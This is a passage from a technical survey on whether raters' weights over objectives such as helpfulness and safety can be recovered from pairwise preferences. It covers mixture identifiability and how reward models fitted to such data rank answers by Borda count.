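How raters view the options also predicts their choices to some extent. *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* (Chang, Gomez and colleagues, 2026) used mouse movements and webcam eye-tracking to predict 59 workers' preferences with 64% accuracy, compared with 55% from the text alone. *Gaze patterns predict preference and confidence in pairwise AI image evaluation* (Papadopoulos, Navaneethan and colleagues, 2026) used gaze to predict preferences between pairs of AI-generated images with 68%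 accuracy.

Some of this attention may result from the decision. In the image study, people's gaze shifted towards the image they would choose about a second before they chose it. In the blurred-text study, 74% of the raters who reread anything returned last to the answer they chose, which de Langis and colleagues interpret as a final check. Even when attention does influence the choice, it shows which part of the text the rater considered, but not which objective they were judging. A rater who lingers on a sentence about dosage may be checking whether it is accurate, clear or safe.

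## Testing whether the weights can be recovered when scores are known

Explanations and eye movements don't reliably show which objective a rater used, so the analyst has to work from the choices. Even with correct scores on every objective and unlimited answers from raters, whether the analyst can recover the weights depends on what they assume about how raters choose. If raters compare weighted sums of the scores, varied pairs are enough. If raters select one objective to compare, with the same probabilities for every pair, some pairs must also have large score differences. If selection can depend on the pair in any way, no amount of data can determine the weights.

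### A rater who adds

Under the weighted-sum model, the log-odds of a choice, $\log\frac{P}{1-P}$, equal $\sum_k w_k d_k$, so each kind of pair gives one linear equation. Ana's log-odds of choosing the cautious answer are 1 on the email pair and −3 on the painkiller pair:

$$-2w_{help} + 3w_{safe} = 1, \qquad -4w_{help} + w_{safe} = -3.$$

The only solution is a weight of 1 on each objective. Two pairs with differences of (2, −1) and (4, −2) would not have determined the weights, because the second equation is twice the first. In general, the differences must span all $K$ dimensions, which is Bower and Balzano's condition with every feature selected.

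The solution gives one number per objective, which is the product of how much the rater cares about that objective and how strongly she perceives differences in it. If Ana saw safety differences at half their size, so that 2 points looked like 1, her $w_{safe}$ would halve, exactly as it would if she cared half as much about safety. No set of pairwise choices can separate the two explanations.

Some objectives have no score difference to put into the equations. Flanigan and Si consider people who want a decision rule to spread harm proportionately across groups. Whether a rule does so in one case depends on what it does in others. They prove that comparisons made one case at a time can't reveal that the most strongly global priorities even exist. A rater who wants a chatbot to tell jokes about every politician or about none has such a priority.

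With only a few choices from each rater, the analyst can narrow the weights only to a range. *When Rubrics Do Not Decide* (2026) took up to four conflict pairs from each of 80 raters who had also scored the answers on several criteria, and ruled out every set of weights that contradicted the rater's choices. For 78 of the 80 raters, at least one set of weights fit all their choices. This is weak support for the weighted sum, because the raters made only 180 choices, an average of 2.25 each, and a single conflict pair can hardly contradict a weighted sum, whichever answer the rater picks.

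### From one set of weights to several

*Learning Pareto-Optimal Rewards from Noisy Preferences*, by Cherukuri and Lala, aims higher. It tries to recover a whole cone of weight vectors, meaning all the directions in which raters might trade off the objectives. Its theorem assumes that the differences are bounded and span the space. With a number of answers of order

$$N = O\!\left(\frac{K\log(1/\delta)}{\epsilon^2}\right),$$

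a logistic regression then finds a weight vector within a constant times $\epsilon$ of the true one. The theorem infers from this that a cone built out of several such estimates is within an angle $\epsilon$ of the true cone, with probability at least $1-\delta$.

The claim about a single vector is correct, but the proof doesn't establish the stated rate. The proof first bounds the error in the average loss by $\epsilon'$, which takes about $1/\epsilon'^2$ answers. The error in the weights is of the order of $\sqrt{\epsilon'}$, so keeping it to $\epsilon$ requires an $\epsilon'$ of about $\epsilon^2$, and therefore about $1/\epsilon^4$ answers. Halving the error in the weights would then take sixteen times as many answers, instead of four times as many under the stated rate. Bower and Balzano's bound does have the faster rate.

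The step to the cone is a more serious problem. If a single weight vector governs the preferences, as assumed, every regression estimates the same vector. If different vectors produced different answers, a regression on the pooled data would return one compromise between them. Cherukuri and Lala get several estimates from regressions on subsets of the data "designed to cover the extreme directions" of the cone. Designing such subsets would require knowing which vector produced which answer, and nobody has recorded that.

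Suppose helpfulness alone decides half the answers and safety alone decides the other half, and differences on the two objectives have the same distribution. The pooled regression and a regression on any large random subset both give equal weights, so the estimated cone is a single ray. The true cone contains every non-negative combination of the two objectives. The theorem's error is still zero, because it measures only how far the estimated vectors are from the true cone, not how far vectors in the true cone are from the estimated ones.

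Recovering several vectors from unlabelled answers is possible under other assumptions. *Identifying two piecewise linear additive value functions from anonymous preference information* (2026) gives a result for two value functions when every answer is truthful. It uses matching questions, which ask what score would make two options equally good. When choices are noisy, fixed selection is a mixture of logistic regressions, so the theory of those mixtures is relevant.

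### Fixed selection

If the sensitivities are known, fixed selection is easy to handle, because the choice probabilities are linear in the selection probabilities. Take $M$ kinds of pair and write $d_k^{(m)}$ for the difference on objective $k$ in kind $m$. Then

$$p_m = \sum_k \pi_k\, \sigma(\beta_k d_k^{(m)}), \qquad \sum_k \pi_k = 1.$$

The shares are identifiable exactly when the matrix with entries $\sigma(\beta_k d_k^{(m)})$, plus a row of ones, has rank $K$. So $K-1$ kinds of pair can be enough, one fewer than for a weighted sum. With two objectives, a single kind of pair gives

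$$\pi_1 = \frac{p - \sigma(\beta_2 d_2)}{\sigma(\beta_1 d_1) - \sigma(\beta_2 d_2)},$$

unless the denominator is zero. Dan, under fixed selection, picks the fuller answer about the wall socket 62.2% of the time, and the formula returns his 70% share for helpfulness.

A smaller denominator also makes the estimate of the share less precise. With 100 answers, the standard error of the share is about 0.06 for the socket pair, where the differences are 2 and −4, and about 0.25 for a pair whose differences are 2 and 1.

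Assuming the wrong sensitivities biases the result. If Dan's sensitivities were really 0.5 but the analyst assumed they were 1, a pair with score differences of 2 and −2 would give an estimated helpfulness share of 62%.

Usually the sensitivities are unknown too, and then small differences are almost useless. Near zero, $\sigma(x) \approx \frac12 + \frac{x}{4} - \frac{x^3}{48}$, so fixed selection gives

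$$P \approx \frac12 + \frac14\sum_k \pi_k\beta_k d_k - \frac{1}{48}\sum_k \pi_k\beta_k^3 d_k^3,$$

and the weighted sum gives

$$P \approx \frac12 + \frac14\sum_k w_k d_k - \frac{1}{48}\Big(\sum_k w_k d_k\Big)^3.$$

The first two terms are the same if $w_k = \pi_k\beta_k$, so we can recover only the products $\pi_k\beta_k$ from small score differences. We can't distinguish a rater who often considers an objective but judges it imprecisely from one who seldom considers it but judges it precisely, or distinguish either from a rater who adds up the weighted scores.

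Pairs that differ on one objective make the problem easiest to see. If the answers tie on everything except objective $k$, a rater who selects another objective tosses a coin, so

$$P = \pi_k\,\sigma(\beta_k d_k) + \frac{1-\pi_k}{2}.$$

The slope of this curve at zero is $\pi_k\beta_k/4$. As $d_k$ grows, the curve levels off at $(1+\pi_k)/2$, which depends only on the share $\pi_k$. A weighted-sum rater's curve approaches 1. The table gives the chance of picking the more helpful answer for three raters whose curves have the same slope at zero.

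| Rater | Gap 0.25 | Gap 1 | Gap 4 | Gap 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed selection, share 0.7, sensitivity 1 | 0.544 | 0.662 | 0.837 | 0.850 |
| Fixed selection, share 0.35, sensitivity 2 | 0.543 | 0.633 | 0.675 | 0.675 |
| Weighted sum, weight 0.7 | 0.544 | 0.668 | 0.943 | 0.996 |

At a gap of 0.5, the first and last raters differ by 0.09 percentage points, and that difference would reach twice its standard error after about 1.2 million answers. At a gap of 4, about 50 answers would be enough.

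The analyst doesn't have to reach the plateau to estimate it. Let $q(x) = 2P(x) - 1$ for a gap of $x$, which equals $\pi_k\tanh(\beta_k x/2)$. Two gaps, one twice the other, then determine both unknowns:

$$\tanh^2\!\Big(\frac{\beta_k x}{2}\Big) = \frac{2q(x)}{q(2x)} - 1, \qquad \pi_k = \frac{q(x)}{\tanh(\beta_k x/2)}.$$

With 1,000 answers at a gap of 2 and another 1,000 at a gap of 4, the estimate of Dan's helpfulness share has a standard error of about 0.035. With gaps of 0.25 and 0.5, the same precision would require more than 60 million answers at each gap.

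The pairs don't have to differ on only one objective. Li, Zhang and Bing (2026), in *Nonparametric Maximum Likelihood Estimation for Mixtures of Logistic Regressions*, consider raters whose weight vector is drawn afresh for each answer from an unknown distribution. If the true distribution has finitely many vectors, the choice probabilities determine all of them and their shares, under three conditions:

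- The differences vary freely in every direction around zero.
- No vector is zero.
- No two vectors are exact opposites.

The result holds even when the competing explanations include continuous distributions of weights, as long as the weights are bounded. Fixed selection with positive sensitivities satisfies the conditions on the vectors because each vector has a single positive entry. So in principle, rich enough data can distinguish Dan from any rater who adds and any mixture of such raters.

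The pairs must vary in their score differences for the weights to be recovered. *Maximum likelihood estimation of a finite mixture of logistic regression models* (2018) gives the example of two logistic components with only an intercept, which single yes-or-no answers can't separate. An analyst whose pairs all have the same score differences faces the same problem. The exact shape of σ matters less, at least for finding which objectives are in use. *Least squares moment identification of binary regression mixtures models* (2018) shows that the directions of the weight vectors can be recovered even if σ is unknown.

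Identifiable weights can still be hard to estimate. If weights vary continuously across raters, their distribution is also identifiable under suitable conditions. But *Semiparametric Identification and Fisher Information* (2016) proves that the quantiles of this distribution, and the share of raters below any given weight, are identified only "irregularly". Their estimation errors therefore shrink more slowly than the usual square-root rate.

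### Other causes of a plateau

Fixed selection predicts a plateau below 100%, but psychologists who study perception see the same plateau when nobody is choosing between objectives. They call the errors that persist at large differences lapses, and fit them with a separate parameter. Suppose a rater adds helpfulness and safety with weights of 1, but guesses 30% of the time. On pairs that differ only in helpfulness, this rater's curve is identical to Dan's and levels off at 85%.

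Safety pairs distinguish the guesser from Dan, because the guesser's curve levels off at 85% on them too, while Dan's levels off at 65%. Converting each rater's plateaus back into shares and adding them gives 0.7 + 0.3 = 1 for Dan, but 0.7 + 0.7 = 1.4 for the guesser.

That check can fail. A rater who adds the two weighted scores but guesses half the time has two plateaus of 75%. So does a rater who never guesses and judges each pair on one objective, chosen with equal probability. If all the sensitivities and weights are 1, the two raters have the same choice probabilities on every pair that differs in only one objective. When one answer is 4 points better on both objectives, the first rater picks it 75% of the time and the second picks it 98% of the time.

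Paying raters more might help distinguish lapses from selection. In the model of *A Costly-information Foundation for Psychometric Curves* (2026), higher stakes reduce the lapse rate and increase sensitivity. If the plateau rose with pay, inattention would be a natural explanation, but better-paid raters might also start looking at more objectives.

An omitted objective can also produce a plateau. Suppose raters add up helpfulness, safety and accuracy, but the analyst has no accuracy scores. If 30% of pairs contain an error serious enough to decide the comparison, and the error is equally likely to be in either answer, the helpfulness curve again levels off at 85%. If raters instead *select* one objective for each comparison, the estimated shares add up to less than 1 when raters sometimes select the missing objective or sometimes guess.

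The theorem about mixtures excludes a weight vector of zero because a rater who guesses on 20% of answers produces the same data as one who goes by safety on 10% and deliberately picks the *less* safe answer on another 10%. An analyst who is willing to rule out the second rater can estimate how often the first one guesses.

A rater who selects one objective at a time may also show no plateau. If the rater selects safety and finds the answers equally safe, they may compare helpfulness next instead of choosing at random. On pairs that differ only in helpfulness, this rater chooses the more helpful answer close to 100% of the time. Pairs in which one answer is much more helpful and the other much safer are more informative here, because the rater faces no tie on either objective and the probability of choosing the more helpful answer approaches $\pi_{help}$.

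Finally, raters with low sensitivity can look like raters who ignore an objective, because their curve is nearly flat over the gaps in the data. *It's not that I don't care, I just don't care very much* (Hess, Stathopoulos and colleagues, 2013) found this among 368 British commuters, who each chose ten times among three trips. A model in which each weight was either zero or one common value implied that 44% of them ignored the fare. When the non-zero weights could vary from person to person, that share fell to zero and the model fitted better. The share ignoring the average length of delays fell from 81% to 48%. The estimated share of raters who ignore an objective therefore depends on how the analyst assumes sensitivity varies between raters, even when each rater has answered several times.

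### Selection that depends freely on the pair

If the shares $s_k(d)$ can depend on the pair in any way, then for given sensitivities the model can fit any choice probability $p$ between the smallest and largest of the objective-specific probabilities $\sigma(\beta_k d_k)$.

To prove this, let objective $a$ have the smallest of these probabilities, $L$, and objective $b$ the largest, $H$. If $L = H$, any shares will do. Otherwise set

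$$s_b = \frac{p - L}{H - L}, \qquad s_a = 1 - s_b,$$

and give the other objectives a share of zero. Both shares lie between 0 and 1, and $s_a L + s_b H = p$. Nothing links the shares for one pair to those for another, so the analyst can repeat this for every pair in the data.

The range always includes the choices of a rater who adds. Give the selecting rater sensitivities of $\beta_k = K w_k$, with positive weights. The weighted-sum total is then

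$$\sum_k w_k d_k = \frac1K\sum_k \beta_k d_k,$$

which is the average of the terms $\beta_k d_k$ and so lies between the smallest and the largest of them. Since σ is increasing, the weighted-sum probability lies between $L$ and $H$. Every weighted-sum rater is therefore observationally equivalent to a rater who looks at one objective at a time, on pairs with a conflict and on pairs without one.

Ana's weights are both 1. A selecting rater with sensitivities of 2 gives the same answers as Ana if safety decides 73% of comparisons on the email pair and 5% on the painkiller pair. Safety's overall share is then 39% if the two pairs are equally common, and 66% if there are nine email pairs for every painkiller pair. Other sensitivities give other shares, so the same choices are consistent with equal weights, with either of these overall shares, and with many others. With three or more objectives,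 the shares for a single pair aren't fixed even if the sensitivities are known.

One thing does survive. Suppose a fraction $p$ of verdicts favours the first answer, and let $S$ be the combined share of the objectives on which it is better. Those objectives produce a verdict for it at most every time, and all the others at most half the time. So $p \le S + (1-S)/2$, which gives

$$S \ge 2p - 1.$$

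If the raters select and 95% of verdicts on a conflict pair favour the safer answer, safety must have decided at least 90% of those verdicts. For Ana's 73%, the bound is only 46%. The bound doesn't require knowing the sensitivities and holds even if raters guess, but it applies to only one kind of pair at a time.

### Restrictions that restore the weights

It might seem reasonable to require only that an objective gets more attention when the difference on it is larger. This isn't enough. For two objectives and any conflict pair, Ana's choices match those of a selecting rater with sensitivities of 1 and

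$$s_{safe} = \frac{\sinh|d_{safe}|}{\sinh|d_{safe}| + \sinh|d_{help}|}, \qquad \sinh x = \frac{e^x - e^{-x}}{2}.$$

This share rises with the safety gap and falls with the helpfulness gap, which is consistent with a plausible theory of attention. *Two-component Mixture Model in the Presence of Covariates* (2018) reports a similar failure in multiple hypothesis testing. Requiring one component's share to rise with a covariate doesn't identify that model either, although stronger assumptions about how the share varies can.

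If the shares are constant, the weights can again be identified under the conditions for fixed selection. The shares can also differ between groups of pairs, such as those for medical questions and those for recipe questions, if they are constant within each group and each group has enough variety.

Another option is to assume a specific formula for attention. The softmax in $a_k + \lambda|d_k|$ has only a few parameters, and *A General Theory for Softmax Gating Multinomial Logistic Mixture of Experts* (2023) proves identifiability for a model of this type, in which a softmax selects a component and the component makes a logistic choice. The proof relies on the identifiability of logistic mixtures, which needs an exception for opposite slopes when there are two outcomes, but positive sensitivities rule out such slopes. *Fast Model Selection and Stable Optimization for Softmax-Gated Multinomial-Logistic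 Mixture of Experts* (2026) notes that the analyst also has to fix one selection logit, for instance at zero, like the last offset in the joint softmax.

Identification that comes from a formula depends on how accurate the formula is. With λ = 1, equal $a_k$ and sensitivities of 1, the softmax rater picks the refusal in the email pair 72.8% of the time, and Ana picks it 73.1% of the time. These rates are close because $\sinh x$ is close to $e^x/2$ unless $x$ is small. Telling the two raters apart would take more than 100,000 answers to that pair. They differ much more when one answer is 2 points better on both objectives, where the softmax rater picks the better answer 88% of the time and Ana picks it 98% of the time.

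Economists face the same problem when they don't know which products a buyer considered. They usually solve it with an exclusion restriction, looking for something that changes what people consider but not what they prefer. *Heterogeneous Choice Sets and Preferences* (2019) cites a study of computer sales that assumed advertising affects which computers buyers know about, but not how much they like them. For raters, the order in which the instructions list the criteria might serve the same purpose. It would have to change how often a rater selects safety without changing how well the rater judges it.

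An exclusion alone may not be enough. One set of conditions in that literature also requires that consideration be independent of preferences, given what the analyst observes, and that the variable that shifts consideration take extreme values. An instruction to judge only safety would be an extreme value if raters obeyed it.

*Discrete Choice under Risk with Limited Consideration* (2019) treats exclusion restrictions as unavoidable, given what econometricians know about identifying such models exactly. It mentions one alternative, for logit preferences. If the same people choose repeatedly, the analyst can instead assume independence and limit how the set of options they consider changes over time. A rater like Dan, who keeps switching for no visible reason, would be hard to fit into such limits.

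### What a weighted sum reports about a rater who selects

An analyst who ignores all this and fits a weighted sum will still get weights. Suppose Dan, under fixed selection with shares of 0.7 and 0.3 and sensitivities of 1, sees only pairs that differ in one objective. Some differ in helpfulness by one fixed gap and the others differ in safety by another. With unlimited answers, the fitted weight on each objective is the log-odds of his choices divided by the gap:

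| Helpfulness gap | Safety gap | Fitted $w_{help}$ | Fitted $w_{safe}$ | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.671 | 0.279 | 2.40 |
| 4 | 4 | 0.410 | 0.149 | 2.75 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.410 | 0.279 | 1.47 |
| 1 | 4 | 0.671 | 0.149 | 4.51 |

The model fits perfectly in every case, so no test of fit on these data would detect the errors. The ratio of Dan's helpfulness share to his safety share is 2.33, and the fitted ratio approaches 2.33 when both gaps are very small. With equal gaps it never rises above 2.80. The serious errors come from unequal gaps. Once Dan's choices have levelled off, a larger helpfulness gap no longer changes them, so the analyst concludes that each point of helpfulness must be worth less. With a helpfulness gap of 10 and a safety gap of 1, the fitted ratio is 0.62, so safety seems to matter more to Dan than helpfulness, although he looks at safety only three times in ten.

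Real datasets contain gaps of many sizes, and the fitted weights depend on how those sizes are distributed, as the result of Pukdee and colleagues implies. If the two objectives typically have gaps of very different sizes, the ratio of their fitted weights will partly reflect that difference.

Reward models have the same problem in another form. Developers usually let a reward model score answers freely instead of making it add up known scores. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that such a model, fitted with the Bradley-Terry formula to unlimited data with hidden context, ranks answers by their Borda count, which is an answer's average chance of beating the other answers in the pool.

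*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) gives a short proof for any distribution of answers and traces the underlying identity to the mathematician Ernst Zermelo. At the best fit, no small change in an answer's reward can improve the likelihood, so each answer's predicted average win rate must equal its actual one. The predicted rate rises with the reward, so of any two answers, the one with the higher actual rate must have the higher reward.

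The average counts each opponent by how often it appears in the comparisons, a dependence that *Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025) writes out explicitly. Changing the opponents can therefore reverse the ranking of two answers. Suppose Dan compares answers to a question about cleaning a drain, with scores for helpfulness and safety:

- A, a fast method that gives off toxic gas: (3, −10)
- B, a slower and harmless method: (2, 0)
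- C, a polite refusal: (0, 0)
- D, a method that doesn't work and is even more dangerous than A: (0, −20)

Dan prefers A to B 51% of the time. If the pool is A, B and C, the average win rate is 0.59 for A and 0.63 for B, so B gets the higher reward. If D replaces C, the rates are 0.74 for A and 0.70 for B, so A gets the higher reward. The order changes because A now has an opponent it beats when Dan goes by safety.

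Training magnifies such differences. In the standard method, the tuned chatbot's probability of giving an answer is proportional to its original probability times $e^{cr}$, where $r$ is the reward and $c$ controls how strongly training favors high reward. Dan and the two answers are the same in both pools, but B's reward is 0.11 higher than A's in the first and 0.13 lower in the second. With $c = 20$, training on the first reward multiplies the odds of B over A by about 9, while training on the second multiplies the odds of A over B by about 14.

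Another result of Siththaranjan and colleagues explains why a very dangerous answer can do so well. They show that the Borda count is an average of an answer's percentile ranks under each hidden context. For a rater who selects objectives as often as Dan but makes no slips, the fitted reward ranks answers by

$$0.7 \times \text{helpfulness percentile} + 0.3 \times \text{safety percentile}.$$

An answer at the 90th percentile for helpfulness and the 1st for safety gets 0.63, and one at the 60th percentile for both gets 0.60. The reward doesn't depend on how far the first answer falls below the rest on safety. So Dan's shares do become weights in the reward, but they apply to ranks within the pool, not to scores. A developer can't use this reward to work out how much helpfulness is worth a given risk. They also prove that, in general, no method can use comparisons with hidden context to recover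 even the ranking of answers by average utility.

*The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training* (2025) gives a small example of the information lost by using rankings. The Borda winner beats its rival by 4 points to 3, although the rival has the higher total utility. The rival never ranks first on any question, and rankings don't record how narrowly it loses.

There is some evidence from real reward models. When Siththaranjan and colleagues trained one on the helpfulness half of HH-RLHF, it scored the harmful answer higher on 52.4% of a set of jailbreak prompts, which are written to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. The figure was 3.7% for a model trained on the harmlessness half and 25.1% for one trained on both halves. The combined data closely resemble those from one rater who selects each objective half the time. A Borda-like average would produce this pattern, though other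 errors in the models may have contributed.

*Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences* (2026) proves that if every hidden context favours one option over another, the fitted reward ranks that option higher. The proof assumes that each context has the same probability for every pair, which is true of fixed selection. Under pair-dependent selection, the fitted reward can rank the options wrongly even when every context agrees, because improving an option can shift the rater's attention to another objective.

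Suppose the base shares are equal, λ is 0.5, and the sensitivities are 0.2 for helpfulness and 1 for safety. An answer that is 4 points safer than its opponent and equally helpful wins 92% of the time. If it is also 2 points more helpful, it wins only 88% of the time, because the rater compares helpfulness more often and judges it poorly. In a pool with four such opponents, the original answer gets a higher reward than the improved one.

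Forcing the reward to be a weighted sum of known scores can also override agreement among annotators. Halpern and colleagues describe a theorem showing that a linear reward fitted to complete data can rank two answers in the opposite order to every annotator. Chloe's fitted weight of −0.53 on helpfulness has a similar effect. It would penalise the more helpful of two equally safe answers, which she never does on average.

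Even without a cycle, the choices can show that no single utility fits. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) proves that one Bradley-Terry model can't represent every mixture of Bradley-Terry models. In the drain example, Dan prefers A to B 51% of the time and B to C 77% of the time. With a single utility, he would have to prefer A to C 77% of the time, but he prefers it only 67% of the time.

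Many developers discard this evidence before fitting a model by replacing raters' individual verdicts on each pair with the majority verdict. According to Halpern and colleagues, the reward then ranks each answer by how many other answers it beats in a majority vote. If raters make no mistakes and judge by helpfulness 70% of the time, the majority favours the more helpful answer on every conflict pair. The 30% of verdicts based on safety disappear from the data, and a weighted sum fitted to what remains would give safety almost no weight.

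## When the objectives themselves are unknown

An analyst can recover Dan's shares if someone has already scored every answer for helpfulness and safety. Often nobody has, and nobody has listed the objectives either. The analyst then has only the verdicts, and must estimate each answer's score on every hidden objective along with how often that objective decides. Let $u_i^{(k)}$ be answer $i$'s score on hidden objective $k$, with the sensitivity multiplied in. Fixed selection then reads

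$$P(i \succ j) = \sum_k \pi_k \, \sigma\big(u_i^{(k)} - u_j^{(k)}\big).$$

This is a mixture of Bradley-Terry models with free scores, like the one Chawla and colleagues fitted to language models' choices.

With $n$ answers and $K$ objectives, there are $K(n-1)$ unknown score differences and $K-1$ free shares, or $Kn - 1$ unknowns in all. Each pair of answers gives one equation, so there are $n(n-1)/2$ equations. With two objectives and four answers, there are 7 unknowns and 6 equations, so almost every mixture has infinitely many others that fit exactly as well. A fifth answer brings the count to 9 unknowns and 10 equations. With two or more objectives, the unknowns outnumber the equations unless raters compare at least $2K+1$ answers with one another. Having enough equations doesn't guarantee a single solution.

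Even a unique solution is unique only up to relabelling of its components. If component 1 decides 70% of comparisons and component 2 decides 30%, swapping the labels 1 and 2 changes no choice probability. Fitting the model also leaves the components unnamed, so the analyst has to read the answers that a component scores highly and judge whether "safety", for example, is a fair description of what they have in common.

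### Two mixtures with the same pairwise choices

Li and colleagues give an example with four answers and raters who make no mistakes. In one mixture, half the verdicts follow the ranking ABCD (A best, D worst) and half follow BADC. In the other, half follow ABDC and half follow BACD.

| Pair | Half ABCD, half BADC | Half ABDC, half BACD |
|---|---|---|
| A over B | 50% (only in ABCD) | 50% (only in ABDC) |
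| A over C | 100% | 100% |
| A over D | 100% | 100% |
| B over C | 100% | 100% |
| B over D | 100% | 100% |
| C over D | 50% (only in ABCD) | 50% (only in BACD) |

The two mixtures can reflect different objectives. Suppose A and B are accurate while C and D contain an error, and A and C are friendly while B and D are brief. In the first mixture, everyone puts accuracy first, and then half the verdicts favour friendliness and half favour brevity. In the second, whoever prefers the friendlier of the two accurate answers prefers the briefer of the two inaccurate ones, so neither a preference for friendliness nor one for brevity explains both choices. There may also be no hidden objectives, because a rater who finds A and B equally good and C and D equally bad, and tosses a coin to break ties, produces the same six percentages.

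Rankings of three answers don't help, because they can't include both the pair A and B and the pair C and D, but rankings of all four do. In the first mixture, A ranks above B exactly when C ranks above D, and in the second, exactly when D ranks above C. With the coin-tossing rater, the two orders are unrelated.

Economists have long known of this problem. *On the (Non-)Uniqueness of Random Non-Expected Utility* (2026) credits Fishburn (1998) with showing that choice data generally don't determine a unique distribution over preferences. In the four-answer example, the distribution isn't unique even if raters pick a favourite from every possible subset. The paper describes two solutions. One is to restrict which preferences the model allows, as Gul and Pesendorfer (2006) did for choices under risk by assuming expected utility. The other is to collect richer data, such as the "random binary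 choice paths" of Dutta and colleagues.

In principle, raters' mistakes can distinguish the two mixtures. If neighbouring answers in each ranking differ by 2 in utility and raters make mistakes at the rates the Bradley-Terry model predicts, A beats C 98.2% of the time in the first mixture and 93.9% in the second. But an analyst who doesn't know the utilities can adjust them to remove this difference, and with four answers this is always possible.

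### How much longer rankings can reveal

The usual model of a noisy ranking is the Plackett-Luce model, which extends the Bradley-Terry model to longer lists. The rater picks the top answer by Luce's rule, where each answer has value $e^u$, then picks the next from those left in the same way, and continues until every answer is ranked.

Zhao, Piech and Xia (2016), in *Learning Mixtures of Plackett-Luce Models*, proved that when raters rank all $m$ options, a mixture of $k$ components is not identifiable if $m \le 2k - 1$. Two components therefore need at least four options, and Zhao et al. proved that four are enough. They conjectured that $2k$ options are also enough for any larger $k$.

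To illustrate their construction, suppose there are three answers, A, B and C, and that B and C have equal values in every component. The chance that A comes first then fully describes a component.

- In one mixture, A comes first 10% of the time in a component with a share of 22%, and 30% of the time in a component with a share of 78%.
- In the other, A comes first 20% of the time in a component with a share of 72%, and 40% of the time in a component with a share of 28%.

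In both mixtures, A is first in 25.6% of rankings, second in 28.8% and last in 45.6%, and B and C are equally likely to come in either order. Each of the six possible rankings therefore has the same probability in both mixtures. An analyst estimating the share of the component in which A is more strongly preferred could report either 78% or 28%, and both would fit the rankings equally well.

The same idea works for any $m$. If every option but one has the same value, a component determines only $m$ numbers, the probabilities that the remaining option takes each position. Any $2k$ lists of $m$ numbers are linearly dependent when $2k > m$, so some nontrivial linear combination of them is zero. Zhao and colleagues choose the components so that $k$ of the coefficients are positive and $k$ are negative. Moving the negative terms to the other side gives two $k$-component mixtures with the same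 distribution over rankings.

A published analysis of an Irish election fitted four components to rankings of five candidates and interpreted the components as voting blocs. Under the theorem, identifying four components requires at least eight candidates, so another set of blocs might fit those votes equally well.

The theorem says that some mixtures are unrecoverable, not that most are. Zhao and colleagues also study generic identifiability, which means that the parameter values that can't be recovered form a set of measure zero. Values drawn at random from any continuous distribution would miss that set with probability 1. They prove that a mixture is generically identifiable if $m \ge 6$ and

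$$k \le \left\lfloor \frac{m-2}{2} \right\rfloor !$$

With eight options, some mixtures of five components are unrecoverable, but almost all mixtures of up to six components can be recovered.

In these theorems $m$ is both the number of options and the length of the ranking. Zhao and Xia (2019), in *Learning Mixtures of Plackett-Luce Models from Structured Partial Orders*, separate the two. Suppose the data contain raters' top $l_1$ options in order, full orders of subsets of $l_2$ options, or shorter versions of either. Then $k$ components are not identifiable if

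$$k \ge \frac{l_1 + l_2 + 1}{2},$$

with $l_2$ set to 1 if raters order no subsets. The total number of options doesn't appear in the condition. With pairwise comparisons alone, $l_1 = 0$ and $l_2 = 2$, so some mixtures of just two components are unrecoverable however many answers the raters compare.

They also prove that each of four kinds of data identifies every mixture of two components, given at least four options:

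- the top three options in order;
- the top two in order, plus all pairwise comparisons;
- the favourite from every subset of two, three or four options;
- full orders of every subset of four.

The third of these is consistent with the four-answer example, where knowing raters' favourites from every subset didn't help. Raters in that example never make mistakes, whereas in a Plackett-Luce model every option has some chance of being chosen. The theorem therefore relies on raters making mistakes, and on those mistakes having exactly the assumed form.

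### Two components from pairs alone

*On the Identifiability of Mixtures of Ranking Models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) proves that pairwise comparisons are nearly always enough to identify a mixture of two Bradley-Terry models. If raters compare every pair among at least five items, then for all parameter values outside a set of measure zero, the choice probabilities determine the scores and share of each component, but not which component comes first.

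Zhang and colleagues turned the choice probabilities into a system of polynomial equations. They then used a general result from algebraic geometry: if such a system has exactly two solutions at one suitable set of parameter values, and at least two almost everywhere, then it has exactly two almost everywhere. They used algebra software to check one case with five items and shares of 0.3 and 0.7. Once the first five items have fixed the shares and their own scores, the two unknown scores of each additional item can be found from linear equations. They also proved a version in which the analyst already knows that the shares are 0.7 and 0.3, but left mixtures of three or more components open.

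Their paper includes an example from the exceptional set. Two components have equal shares, and every item except the first two has value 1 in both. In one mixture, the first two items both have value $t$ in one component and $1/t$ in the other. In the second mixture, the first item has value $t$ and the second has $1/t$ in one component, and these values are swapped in the other. In both mixtures, each item in any pair is chosen 50% of the time. Pairwise comparisons therefore can't show whether raters who value one of the first two items highly also value the other highly or give it a low value.

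Exact ties like these may be rare, but mixtures that are almost unrecoverable are not. If no two answers differ by more than 0.5 in utility within either component, a single rater with the weighted average of the two components' utilities would match each of the mixture's choice probabilities to within about 0.13 percentage points. Detecting even the largest difference would take roughly 600,000 comparisons of the most informative pair.

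The theorem also needs verdicts on all ten pairs of the same five answers. A dataset with a new prompt and a new pair of answers for every verdict has no such set of pairs. The analyst must then assume something about how scores depend on the text, and whether the components are identifiable depends on that assumption.

### One answer from each person

Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, reach a more pessimistic conclusion about pairs. In their analysis, each rater scores an answer by adding up its known features with personal weights $\beta$. They prove that binary choices don't identify the distribution of $\beta$ among raters when the analyst sees only one choice from each.

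The proof is a single example. If half the raters have weights $\beta$ and the other half have the opposite weights $-\beta$, each answer wins half the time in every pair, because $\sigma(t) + \sigma(-t) = 1$. This holds for any size of $\beta$, so strongly divided raters produce the same win rates as mildly divided ones, or as raters who choose at random.

Asking raters to choose among three answers reveals the division between them. Suppose a question gets a cautious, a moderate and a bold answer, with boldness scores of −1, 0 and 1. Half the raters put a weight of 2 on boldness and half put −2. When asked for their favourite, they pick the moderate answer 12% of the time and each of the others 44% of the time. Raters choosing at random would pick each answer a third of the time.

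For the general case, Chidambaram and colleagues restate a theorem by Fox and colleagues (2012). The distribution of weights is identifiable from a single choice per person under these conditions:

- Each choice is among at least three options.
- The features of the options vary over an open region that includes zero.
- The raters' weights are independent of the options they see.
- The moments of the distribution don't grow too fast (the Carleman condition), which is true of normal, uniform and exponential distributions.

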